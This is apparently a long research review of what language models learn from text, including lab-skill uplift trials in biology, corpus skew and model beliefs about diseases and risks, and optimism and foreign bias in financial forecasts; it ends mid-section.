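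Someone who holds concealed knowledge could write it down at any time. Asking the right question can bring out knowledge that is missing because of mismatched salience, and unrecognised knowledge often becomes explicit as a field matures. Ostensive knowledge, by definition, cannot be told in words or pictures, so someone has to demonstrate it. Uncognised knowledge may also be impossible to tell, though Collins notes that philosophers disagree about whether that will always be true.

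Knowledge can seem impossible to explain for a long time and then turn out to be teachable. For about 20 years, a team in Moscow reported that sapphire crystals vibrated for far longer than any Western laboratory could measure. One scientist told Collins that the Russian experiments involved a lot of "black magic". A Glasgow team repeated the result in 1999, after several exchanges of visits, and one of its members later repeated it at Stanford with no Russian present. Collins suggests that adding a little information to published reports would help others repeat such work.

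Even knowledge that nobody can put into words may be learnable from text. Collins wrote that people could pass on abilities like forming sentences only through apprenticeship and unconscious imitation. Language models have since learned to form sentences mainly from written examples, and they can learn sarcasm the same way. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, explains that Collins came to see much tacit knowledge as belonging to society rather than to individuals. If so, a very large sample of a society's writing might contain some of it.

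AI models can learn much more from text about drafting a contract than about holding a scalpel, because contracts are themselves examples of drafting, while writing about a manual skill only describes it. Expert judgment falls in between, because only some decisions are on record. According to the Straits Times column, the investment firm Bridgewater found that general models could pick out relevant information from news and financial documents only about 50% of the time, and that better prompts didn't help. A smaller model trained with the firm's own experts and data reached about 85%.

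### Tests of laboratory know-how

Researchers have tested what models know about practical laboratory work, largely because they worry that models could help someone make a biological weapon. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn laboratory skills from mentors and hands-on practice, which a model's training does not include. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) warn in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* against relying on people's inexperience as a safeguard.

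Models do very well on written tests of this knowledge. Virologists developed and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover practical problems in the laboratory. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts who sat this and similar tests had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues. The laser builders got their missing knowledge from other laboratories, so the rule against asking colleagues may have made the experts look less capable than they are at work.

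A model can beat a specialist without getting most answers right. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that, on a similar test about human pathogens, a score of 31% is higher than the median for experts answering questions in their own areas.

OpenAI tests unwritten knowledge more directly with an unpublished set of multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, described in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). An outsider would have to track down a paper's authors or know people in the field to answer the tacit-knowledge questions. Only people who had tried a procedure themselves were supposed to know the answers to the troubleshooting questions. Every model tested scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among PhD-level experts, but none scored above 80%, the experts' consensus score.

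These results are strong evidence against the idea that models know only what is in textbooks. However, someone had to write an answer to each question, so the tests can cover only knowledge that people can put into words, and they can't measure whether a model's advice would improve anyone's manual skill.

### Novices at the bench

A randomised trial can measure whether advice helps in practice. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups worked without a teacher for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

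The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks. Four people with models completed them (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a large effect. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate.

The models did seem to help people get further. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that people with models were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

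In cell culture, one of the core tasks, 55% of novices with only the internet succeeded, as did 69% of those with models. The researchers had expected novices to find it difficult, and people usually learn it from a mentor, so these results are evidence against the view that laboratory skills require one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A video can show what a written description leaves out, so an audit should record whether a public source is text or video.

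*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to test whether the models gave good advice that the novices lacked the skill to carry out. It focused on a task that begins with planning on a computer, where a text-based model should be most useful. The original study counted 56 participants in the model group as having requested the right materials, but only 12 went on to succeed, which suggested that most failures happened at the bench.

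The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials and then used the wrong ones. Of the 60 people who requested anything, 31 had a plan in their final attempt that could not have worked. Another 17 had a workable plan but still failed, and 12 succeeded. So 41% of the people with a workable plan succeeded, about double the 21% from the original count. People who planned well may also have been better at practical work, so the 41% might not apply to the others. Still, the models often gave wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to what current models could do.

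Newer trials are slow to appear. According to METR's account, written by one of the trial's authors, the trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test. Four new leading models came out while the trial was running.

### Why good answers may not help

A written test gives the model a clear question, prepared by someone with experience who has already noticed the problem, described it in technical terms and included the relevant evidence. At the bench, a novice has to do all of that before the model can help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may also fail to recognise a wrong answer or to think of the right follow-up question. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) adds that tests built from images chosen for scientific papers may miss the ambiguous images and failed experiments of ordinary lab work.

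People also lose some of what a model knows when they use it. Zhang and colleagues gave novices written and programming tasks in biology, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice. The study was small, with only ten people taking the written tests. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, concludes that models may help much more with analysis on a computer than with physical work.

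The steps of a practical task also depend on one another. Suppose a beginner following a ten-step procedure manages one delicate manual step only 10% of the time. Even if a model's help made the other nine steps certain to succeed, the beginner would complete the procedure only 10% of the time, but a test that gave equal marks for each step would record an excellent score.

Models can also know the relevant facts and still choose badly. In LabBench, five leading models worked through 20 past decisions using the records the laboratory had at the time. The researchers scored each answer against criteria based on what the laboratory had decided, which may not always have been the only sound choice. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria. Across all five models, the pass rate was 47% on criteria for identifying something, but 21% on criteria for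 choosing or ranking. No model met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

The researchers then tested GPT-6 Astra on five central decisions that every model had got wrong. For each one, they gave it one extra sentence that pointed to evidence it already had, without stating the answer. It got all five right, with one attempt at each. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the biological knowledge but don't reliably recall it when a task requires it.

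The extra sentences themselves contained some expertise, though. One told the model to rank first the experiment that could distinguish a cause from a bystander, which is the sort of thing an experienced biologist would suggest. In Collins's terms, the researchers had corrected a mismatch in salience. An expert working with the model might well have added that sentence, but a novice would probably not have known it was needed.

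## How the frequency and slant of text become a model's beliefs

A model that has read skewed text doesn't necessarily give skewed answers, because it may also have read the correct figure or learned to allow for the skew. To find out which happens, researchers compare three measurements of the same thing: how often a claim appears in the corpus, what the model believes, and what is true. (A model's "belief" here means only the estimate that its answers imply.)

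In the invented example from earlier, a method succeeds half the time, but 75% of the published reports describe successes. A model that estimates the success rate at 75% has reproduced the skew, one that estimates 50% has corrected it, and one that estimates 85% has amplified it. An estimate of 30% would mean that something other than the number of reports had shaped the answer. Without a count of the reports in the corpus, nobody could tell whether an estimate of 75% came from the text or from some other fault in the model. Even a close match doesn't prove that the text caused the answer. Testing that requires changing the text and retraining the model.

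A model's estimate of how common something is also depends on how researchers measure it. They can ask the model for a rate, or they can measure the probabilities it assigns to different endings of a sentence. Because pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write, it may assign "murdered" a higher probability than "breathing" after "The person was" and still answer correctly when asked which is more common. Sentence-completion tests are therefore weaker evidence than direct questions about how a model would answer a professional.

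### Diseases and demographic groups

In *Cross-Care*, Chen, Gallifant and colleagues (2024) made all three measurements for diseases. They searched The Pile, an 825-gigabyte public collection of English text, and counted how often the names of 89 diseases appeared within 50, 100 or 250 tokens of a word for one of six racial or ethnic groups or three genders.

To get the models' estimates, they wrote ten sentence templates, one of which states that patients with a given disease are usually from a given group in America. They filled in every combination of disease and group, averaged each model's scores across the templates, and ranked the groups for each disease. Their main test used the Pythia and Mamba model families, both trained only on The Pile. They took the real figures from official US health statistics, which had suitable data for only 15 of the 89 diseases.

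They compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of groups and checks whether two rankings put them in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated ones. Five groups make ten pairs, so two rankings that agree on the order of seven pairs and disagree on three have a tau of 0.4.

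Tau between the models' rankings and real prevalence was close to zero for models of every size, for both race and gender. The models' rankings usually matched The Pile better than reality, especially for gender, which suggests that the models inherited some of its skew. But the match with The Pile was also loose. Indigenous people came second to last in The Pile for 86 of the 89 diseases, while the models put Hispanic people in that position for almost all of them. Larger models matched The Pile less closely on gender than smaller ones did.

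Chen and colleagues also tested models with more varied training, including Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, in four languages. The highest tau against real prevalence was 0.33 and the median was −0.05. The official data on gender cover only men and women, so an average tau of 0.33 on gender would mean ordering the two correctly for 10 of 15 diseases. Further training on medical text did not bring the models' rankings closer to real prevalence.

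The study's word counts can include "white blood cells" as a mention of White people, 15 diseases is a small sample, and all the models are now old. The template also concerns which group most patients belong to, while the statistics give the rate of disease within each group. White people make up about 58% of the US population and Native Americans about 0.7%, so if a disease affected 10% of White people and 15% of Native Americans, there would still be more than 50 White patients for every Native American one. A model that gave "usually White" the highest probability would be right about most patients but would rank the two groups wrongly by prevalence. This problem hardly affects the comparison by gender, because men and women are about equally numerous, so the near-zero tau there is more convincing.

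In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4's associations between race and disease only partly matched those in RedPajama, a corpus of 1.2 trillion tokens. They counted mentions of 18 diseases in the corpus and compared them with real prevalence and with patient cases that GPT-4 had invented. Words for Black people made up 46% of the racial terms near disease names, although Black people are 12% of the population. GPT-4 exaggerated this further, most of all for hypertension, prostate cancer, HIV, lupus and sarcoidosis. But it also over-represented Hispanic people among tuberculosis patients, where the corpus under-represented them. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may make some associations indirectly, for example by linking a group with poverty and poverty with illness.

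The two studies even differ on which group the text mentions most. White people were the most-mentioned group for 87 of the 89 diseases in The Pile, while Black people were the most-mentioned group overall in RedPajama. The corpora, diseases and keyword lists all differed, and "black" and "white" are also colours, so such counts are only a rough measure of what a model's training text contains about each group.

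### From counting words to testing models

Reporting bias was a problem for AI researchers long before chatbots. Gordon and Van Durme recount that Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge, once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because it contained only famous people from that period. Knext, a program that extracted general claims from text, found nearly a million statements implying that a person may have eyes, but fewer than 1,600 implying that a person may have a spleen. On the web, "won the race" appeared six times as often as "lost the race", though most races have more losers than winners.

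A program that counts statements will inherit such distortions, but a language model can generalise from what it reads. Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, tested whether this helps. They used American statistics to estimate how often people do or experience various things over a lifetime. They then compared these estimates with word counts from the web and with the scores that three early models gave to words completing sentences such as "The person is". They measured the gap with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. All three models were further from reality than the web counts, which had a divergence of 2.94, compared with 3.08 for RoBERTa and 3.77 for both BERT and GPT-2.

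The models were more accurate than the counts on some everyday actions, such as blinking and eating, but exaggerated rare events such as dying even more than the text did. Their errors seemed to depend on their training data. BERT, whose training data included Wikipedia and its many biographies of dead people, overestimated dying. RoBERTa, which was trained on web text, overestimated newsworthy events such as being murdered or arrested. These were completion tests, so they mainly show what the models predicted writers would mention.

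Liu and colleagues tested models on the colours of objects and found that larger models can come closer to human judgment than the counts do. Typical colours are an easy case, though, because nearly everyone knows them and some texts state them outright.

### Newer models

Tests of newer models give mixed results. Plečko (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, built a benchmark of real population statistics in economics, health, education and social behaviour. One example is the sex of computer science graduates in the United States, where the correct answer is a distribution. Models performed poorly overall, but the benchmark has no corpus counts, so it can't show how much of the error came from skewed text.

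*Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion* (2025) compares the jobs of characters that models invented with global employment estimates and with a measure of text, word counts from Google Books. Managers make up 3.5% of the world's workers but 13.5% of Llama 4's characters, the highest share among the models. Clerical workers make up 4.9% of the world's workers and 15.4% of Llama 3.3's characters. The books are skewed too. Farm, forestry and fishery workers and people in elementary occupations together account for only 1.7% of all mentions of jobs.

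A model that estimates employment accurately may still invent characters who don't match those estimates, because the two tasks are different. *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) reports that models reproduced the gender patterns of different countries when asked about them, but favoured men when generating media in local languages. A model might likewise state the correct failure rate for a type of project and then write a plan that doesn't account for it.

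Models can also get most of a subject right and still make consistent errors. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased* (2024), models correctly ranked many places by population density and infant mortality, but consistently ranked places in Africa and India too low on density. The study describes these errors as systematic but not severe.

Sometimes a model's predictions run opposite to the word frequencies in the text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined an older model that specialises in hospital notes. The word "refused" appeared 15.4 times per 10,000 tokens in notes about Black patients and 7.8 times in notes about White patients. Yet when the patient was Black, the model gave lower probabilities to words of this kind, which describe a patient actively doing something. Its predictions went the opposite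 way from the word counts in 21 of 32 comparisons. Word counts alone are therefore a poor way to predict a particular model's output.

Nobody appears to have repeated Cross-Care on the leading models of 2026. Chen and colleagues left out models available only through a company's interface, because most companies do not reveal the scores the method needs. Researchers could still ask those models directly how common each disease is in each group, which would also be closer to how doctors use them.

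### How many documents it takes to learn a fact

The evidence that text frequency matters is stronger for individual facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in several corpora mentioned both the subject and the answer of each of thousands of trivia questions. For a question about where Dante was born, they counted documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when its corpus had around 10 such documents, and more than 55% when it had around 10,000.

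To test whether rare questions are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues checked people's accuracy on one of the question sets. People who could read the relevant text were most accurate on the questions with the fewest related documents, the opposite of the pattern for models.

They also tested causation by training a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time after removing every relevant document for a sample of questions, about 30% of the corpus. The retrained model did much worse on questions that had previously had many relevant documents and about as badly as before on those that had always had few. This is better evidence of causation than Cross-Care provides, because the researchers changed the text themselves. However, their counts of relevant documents were imprecise, since only a third of the documents they checked by hand contained enough information to answer the question.

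*On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) found that models did best on names and other terms that appeared between 1,000 and 100,000 times, and worse on both rarer and more common ones, so more documents do not always mean better answers. The study also examines Arabic words with several meanings. If a name is also an everyday word, many of the documents that contain it may have nothing to do with the person or place.

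Adding another corpus may not fill the gaps. Kandpal and colleagues ranked the questions by how many relevant documents each of five corpora contained, and found that facts that were rare in one corpus were usually rare in the others (correlations between the rankings were 0.87 to 0.97). From the trend in model size, they estimated that a model might need a quadrillion parameters to answer the rarest questions well, assuming the training methods of 2022. Retrieval, which gives the model documents to read when it answers, reduced the problem.

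In these experiments, repetition helped because most of the documents agreed on a correct answer. It could just as easily strengthen a wrong answer that most documents agreed on.

### Why shared slant is worse than scattered error

Suppose 100 documents answer a question, and 60 of them are wrong. If the 60 are spread evenly over 12 different wrong answers, each wrong answer appears 5 times and the correct one appears 40 times. A model that simply copies these frequencies will give the correct answer more often than any other, even though most of the documents are wrong. If all 60 documents make the same mistake, the model will usually repeat it.

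Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models go further and favour correct answers that are no more frequent than wrong ones. The training text contained each of 5,000 mathematical problems twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. The test then measured how much of the model's probability went to the correct solution:

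share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + Σ P(each possible wrong solution)]

A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, while smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the errors followed a false rule, no model scored above 50%. The 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where both solutions were the same length.

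The result depends on the measure. If the test compares the correct solution with only one wrong one, the 86-million-parameter model assigns the correct one a higher probability 87% of the time. But a model that copies frequencies can also rank the correct solution first in such a comparison, because it divides the rest of its probability among many possible errors. An earlier version of Krestnikov's work based one of its main arguments on this kind of comparison, and the new version withdraws that argument.

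Errors also did more damage when the model could predict them. In models of 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct share fell from 55% to 43% when the choice of wrong answer followed a pattern the model could learn. However, models did not always favor a consistent error. When a false rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution, the correct solution's share was 55.6% in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this exception.

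Professional writing contains both random errors and shared omissions. Mistyped doses probably differ from one another, so documents with the correct dose will outnumber those with any particular typo. But thousands of authors have the same reasons to report successes and leave out failures, so their omissions skew the text in the same direction. Models that write training text can pass these omissions on. Kamath and colleagues found that negation and before-and-after relations were still rare in image-training data where GPT-4 had written many of the descriptions.

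The comparison with Krestnikov's experiments is imperfect. Half the solutions in those experiments were false, whereas a slanted literature can consist entirely of true reports. The models were also small and trained only on mathematics. A large model has been trained on text about publication bias, and might use that knowledge to correct for it.

### News coverage and estimates of risk

Newspapers have over-reported dramatic deaths for decades. *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers* (2020) describes a study of two American newspapers from 1975, which found that they under-reported every form of disease and over-reported violent and catastrophic deaths. In 1978, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that people had a similar bias, overestimating deaths from causes such as homicide and underestimating deaths from causes such as diabetes.

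More recent work, such as Pachur's *The perception of dramatic risks: Biased media, but unbiased minds*, casts doubt on whether the news is to blame. According to a press release from the science news service idw, deaths among people's own acquaintances affect their perception of risk more than media coverage does. A language model has no acquaintances, so it lacks this check on what it reads in the news. But it has probably read official death statistics that few people look at.

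No published study appears to have tested which of these has more influence on a current model's estimates. RoBERTa's overestimates of murder and arrest are the nearest evidence, but they come from completion tests on an old model. A better test would ask for the annual deaths from each of the 15 causes in Our World in Data's comparison, then fit this equation:

log(model's estimate) = a + b·log(actual deaths) + c·log(news coverage)

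If the model follows the statistics, b should be close to 1 and c close to 0. A clearly positive c would mean that causes with more coverage get higher estimates than their death counts justify. Since the model may have memorised the official figures, the test should also include tasks that depend on them indirectly, such as deciding which safety measures a town should pay for. Researchers can test the effect of coverage more directly by adding missing news to a prompt, as they have done in finance.

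### Predicting experiments that nobody had published

If models treat published results as accurate, they should overestimate effect sizes, meaning how much difference a treatment makes. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) had GPT-4 play the participants in 154 psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects, but only 19% of its confidence intervals contained the original effect size, and most of its effects were larger than the originals. Where the original study had found no significant effect, GPT-4 found one 72% of the time. The original studies all came from leading journals, so publication bias may already have inflated their results.

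Published experiments are a poor test of whether a model can predict results, because it may have read them. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 70 preregistered survey experiments. They asked it to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond to each version of a survey, and took the difference in responses between versions as its prediction. Across 476 effects, the predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real results, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did.

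The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. Steve Bickley, of the Queensland University of Technology, describes GPT-4's predictions as surprisingly good. Correlations remained high for experiments that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so the model was not just reproducing memorized results. But it systematically overestimated the size of the effects.

A model's predictions can correlate well with the true effects and still overstate their size. If three treatments have true effects of 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect although every prediction is double the true value. Someone could rely on such a model to choose which of several treatments to try, but not to decide whether the best one is worth its cost.

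A model that had learned from a literature of inflated effects would be expected to produce these results, but there are other possible causes. Spin, the favourable wording of results, could push estimates in the same direction. Simulated people may also respond more uniformly than real ones, and less variation within each group makes a standardised effect look larger. To separate these explanations, researchers could train models on matched collections of text with and without the unpublished null results.

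Other prediction tests show that models have learned a lot from research. In Chen, Hu and Lu's *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025), a system built on language models predicted the outcomes of 276 economics experiments with 78% accuracy, though it had difficulty with topics such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Experts in Predicting Study Outcomes* reports that models predicted neuroscience results correctly 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human experts. A model with further training in neuroscience reached 86%. These tests don't resolve the question of publication bias, because tests that use published results can't show how well a model would predict experiments that researchers abandoned or never wrote up.

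### What post-training changes

Post-training may not remove the skew that a model picks up from text. In Cross-Care, Chen and colleagues found that none of the post-training methods they examined made the models' rankings match real disease prevalence better, and some attempts to reduce bias made the match worse.

Text frequency can also affect post-training. Developers often use a reward model, a program that scores answers, to steer a model towards responses that people prefer. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested ten reward models on single-word answers to questions that asked for the best, greatest or worst thing. All ten gave higher scores to more common words on the "best" question, as did eight on "greatest" and seven on "worst". Common words tend to be more positive, but after the researchers adjusted for this, the effect still appeared in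 two models on "best", five on "greatest" and eight on "worst". The researchers suggest that it comes from the pretrained models on which developers build reward models.

Ordinary further training can have a similar effect. *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) tested whether models could tell when one statement follows from another. The models did better when word frequencies happened to favor the right answer, and training them for this task made them rely more on frequency.

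Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, set out to measure how post-training affects optimism. They gave 16 models 60 short scenarios, such as someone taking an exam, and asked separately for the probability of a good outcome and of the corresponding bad one. The two answers should add up to 100%. The benchmark's score is

score = P(success) − [100 − P(failure)]

Cho and Koshiyama call a positive score optimistic and a negative one pessimistic. By this standard, 14 models were optimistic, and only Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 were pessimistic. But the score equals the sum of the two answers minus 100, so swapping the answers doesn't change it, as the examples below show.

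| Probability of success | Probability of failure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 0 |
| 60% | 60% | +20 |
| 70% | 15% | −15 |

The score measures inconsistency, so it can't establish optimism without a separate look at the two answers. A model that is sure of success and one that is sure of failure both score zero, and a positive score may mean only that a model overrates whichever outcome the question mentions. The last row, the paper's own example of a distorted judgment about a startup, would count as pessimistic even though the model thinks success is far more likely than failure.

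The benchmark is still useful for comparing models before and after post-training. Cho and Koshiyama did this for 11 pairs, each with the same architecture and pretraining. After post-training, scores fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs and rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs. Some of the Llama models gave usable answers only about 60% of the time before post-training, so their changes are less certain. Post-training can evidently change a model's probability judgments a great deal, in a direction that depends on the model family, so a user can't tell from the corpus alone which way a finished model will lean.

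To tell whether a model's optimism comes from its training text or from post-training, researchers would need to ask the model about ventures with known success rates, both before and after post-training. If the model already overestimated success before post-training, and by about as much as published reports do, the text would be the likely source. An error that appeared only afterward would likely come from post-training.

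OptimismBench also included questions that stated the base rate, such as a 25% acceptance rate. Every model repeated the stated figure, and the inconsistency disappeared. A general warning about optimism was much less effective, lowering GPT-5.4's average estimate by only 3.6 points. When a scenario gave no base rate, one sentence of favourable background, such as a founder's ten years in the industry, raised the estimates of the two models tested by 13 to 15 points.

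## Finance: published strategies, news coverage and private trading knowledge

Unlike people in most fields, traders have a reason to publish their failures and keep quiet about their successes. If a trader notices that a certain kind of share is usually too cheap, everyone who hears about it can buy the same shares, which pushes up the price and shrinks the profit. The chance that someone writes up a trading method (w in the first section's formula) therefore probably falls as the method becomes more valuable. The web has plenty of financial writing, but it probably contains few of the methods that still make good money.

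### What happens to a strategy after publication

Researchers can measure how trading strategies perform after academics publish them, although nobody can count the strategies that traders keep secret. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 characteristics that published studies had linked to later share returns, such as a company's size or its shares' recent performance. For each characteristic, they built a portfolio that buys the fifth of shares that should do best and bets against the fifth that should do worst. They compared the portfolio's returns during the years the original study covered, between the end of the study's data and its publication, and after publication.

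During the years covered by the original studies, the average portfolio earned 0.58% a month. Its return was 26% lower between the end of those years and publication, and 58% lower after publication. The first fall largely reflects luck, because researchers try many characteristics and some look profitable by chance. McLean and Pontiff treat 26% as the most that luck could explain, since some traders may have learned of the findings before publication. They estimate that at least the other 32 percentage points come from traders acting on the published research. As McLean told Fortune (2012), this trading moves prices "more in line with fundamental values", which makes the strategy less profitable.

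The economist John Cochrane had offered a reason to expect that returns would not fall after publication. If shares with some characteristic earn more because they are riskier, investors who learn about it have no reason to change their portfolios, and the higher return should last. The fall after publication is evidence that risk isn't the whole explanation. It was also larger for shares that are cheap to trade, as one would expect if traders were exploiting the research. But the returns did not disappear, and risk or trading costs may explain what was left. One exception to the fall is momentum, the strategy of buying recent winners, whose returns rose after a well-known paper described it in 1993. The size of the average fall is also uncertain, since McLean and Pontiff's May 2013 draft, which covered 82 characteristics, put it at about 35%.

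The original studies reported average returns of 0.58% a month. If a model trained on them uses that figure as a forecast, the forecast will be more than twice the average return after publication. The model could correct for this if its training also included McLean and Pontiff's work, but it would still lack information about any method that its inventor kept private.

### Forecasting companies whose news is in another language

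Company news is public, but a model may have been trained on much less of it in one language than in another. Cao, Wang and Yi (2026), in *When LLMs Go Abroad*, tested how this affects financial forecasts. They gave OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 the name and ticker symbol of each of 4,978 companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges, and asked them to predict its share price and earnings per share for 31 December 2024. According to the developers, the models' training data ended five to six months before that date. Each model also wrote a short description of each company, which the researchers scored for tone using a dictionary of positive and negative financial words.

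ChatGPT's answers were more optimistic on all three measures. The table shows the average difference after adjusting for company characteristics such as size, profitability and debt.

| | ChatGPT minus DeepSeek | With web search | With Chinese news supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price (yuan) | +2.42 | +0.53 | −0.80 |
| Earnings per share (yuan) | +0.40 | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Tone of description | +0.11 | +0.06 | +0.01 |

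The differences in the first two columns are statistically significant, and the difference in the last is not. The price difference of 2.42 yuan equals 12.5% of the average actual price, and the earnings difference equals 68% of average actual earnings. ChatGPT's average error was also about 12% larger than DeepSeek's for prices and 68% larger for earnings. Cao and colleagues call this "foreign bias", because it reverses the home bias of human investors, who tend to favour companies from their own country.

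They suspected that ChatGPT's training data lacked Chinese news. Between June 2022 and June 2024, the average company in the sample appeared in about 27 articles in Chinese financial media but fewer than two in American media. The Chinese articles were more often negative than positive, while the American ones were very slightly more often positive. To measure the imbalance for each company, the researchers calculated

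news gap = (Chinese articles − US articles) / (Chinese articles + US articles)

separately for negative and positive news. A company with nine negative articles in Chinese and one in American media has a negative-news gap of 0.8.

If missing news causes the bias, ChatGPT should be too optimistic where it lacks bad news and too pessimistic where it lacks good news. The price forecasts fit this well. When the two countries' media had published equal amounts of negative news, ChatGPT's forecast was only about 0.3 yuan above DeepSeek's, but when all the negative news was Chinese, it was about 3 yuan above. For positive news, the difference moved the other way, from 4.4 yuan above when coverage was equal to 0.7 yuan below when it was all Chinese. General optimism about China would not produce this reversal. Cao and colleagues report the same reversal for earnings, but their estimates imply only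 that ChatGPT's excess optimism shrank, from 0.47 to 0.30 yuan per share.

Three comparisons support the same explanation. Chinese companies that also trade on an American exchange publish more in English, and the difference between the models was about 30% smaller for their prices and 55% smaller for their earnings. The models did not differ significantly on 5,844 American companies, which both have probably read plenty about. They also did not differ significantly on 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names, so the names alone did not make ChatGPT optimistic.

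The table's last column shows the most useful test for anyone who relies on a model. Cao and colleagues gave both models summaries of all the Chinese articles about each company from the two years before the cut-off, and the difference disappeared. ChatGPT lowered its price forecasts by about 3.2 yuan on average, while DeepSeek's average barely changed. Two other changes worked less well. Letting the models search the web removed 78% of the price difference but only 44% of the difference in tone, and asking in Mandarin reduced the differences by about a third.

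Because the difference vanished completely, Cao and colleagues infer that the news was missing from ChatGPT's training data rather than present but poorly learned. That inference is less certain. The prompt included an instruction to judge each company "based on the information above", which could lead a model to ignore anything it had only partly learned. Some of the numbers are also odd. Two years of news changed DeepSeek's average price forecast by just 0.002 yuan, which is surprisingly little even for a model already trained on all of it. For tone, a second analysis of the same data implies that ChatGPT became much more negative than DeepSeek, which contradicts the +0.01 in the table.

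### Objections, and a possible effect on human analysts

In a discussion of *When LLMs Go Abroad*, the finance professor Bohui Zhang (2026) found the evidence convincing but raised nine points about it, including whether the forecasts are accurate enough to be useful. Zhang calculated from the published figures that even DeepSeek's price forecasts were wrong by an average of 8.83 yuan, more than 40% of the average forecast. The same calculation for earnings gives an average error of about 2.7 yuan per share, when average earnings were about 0.6 yuan. The price prompt didn't include the current share price, so some of the error in the price forecasts may come from a model getting the June share price wrong. That would still be a lack of information, but it would be weak evidence of how well the model judges a company's prospects.

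Zhang also questioned the test with invented companies. Both models made forecasts for these companies, so they can evidently forecast without knowing anything about a company, and their forecasts for real companies may depend less on specific news than the study suggests. He also suggested that the difference between the models might arise because DeepSeek has had more contact with Chinese users. Supplying news removed the difference while the models' users stayed the same, which weighs against this explanation, but a model shaped by its users might also respond to news differently.

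The study used one forecast date and, apart from a check with a small version of GPT-5, one pair of models. Zhang suggested testing how widely the result applies by repeating the study on other dates and with other American and Chinese models. He also suggested looking for cases where ChatGPT has the advantage, such as Chinese companies under American sanctions, whose troubles may get more coverage in English. Another test would compare one model's forecasts for Chinese and American companies, which is closer to how economists study home bias in people.

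Human analysts may now be picking up the same bias. Cao and colleagues compared earnings forecasts for Chinese companies by analysts in the United States and in China, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The American analysts became more optimistic relative to the Chinese ones by 0.4% of the share price. The shift was larger where negative news was mostly Chinese, and it reversed where positive news was mostly Chinese. But nobody recorded which analysts used AI. The estimated shift for American companies was 0.26%, which was not statistically significant but not much smaller than 0.4%. Other events of those years could also have affected the two groups differently, and Cao and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive.

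### Which companies a model has firm views about

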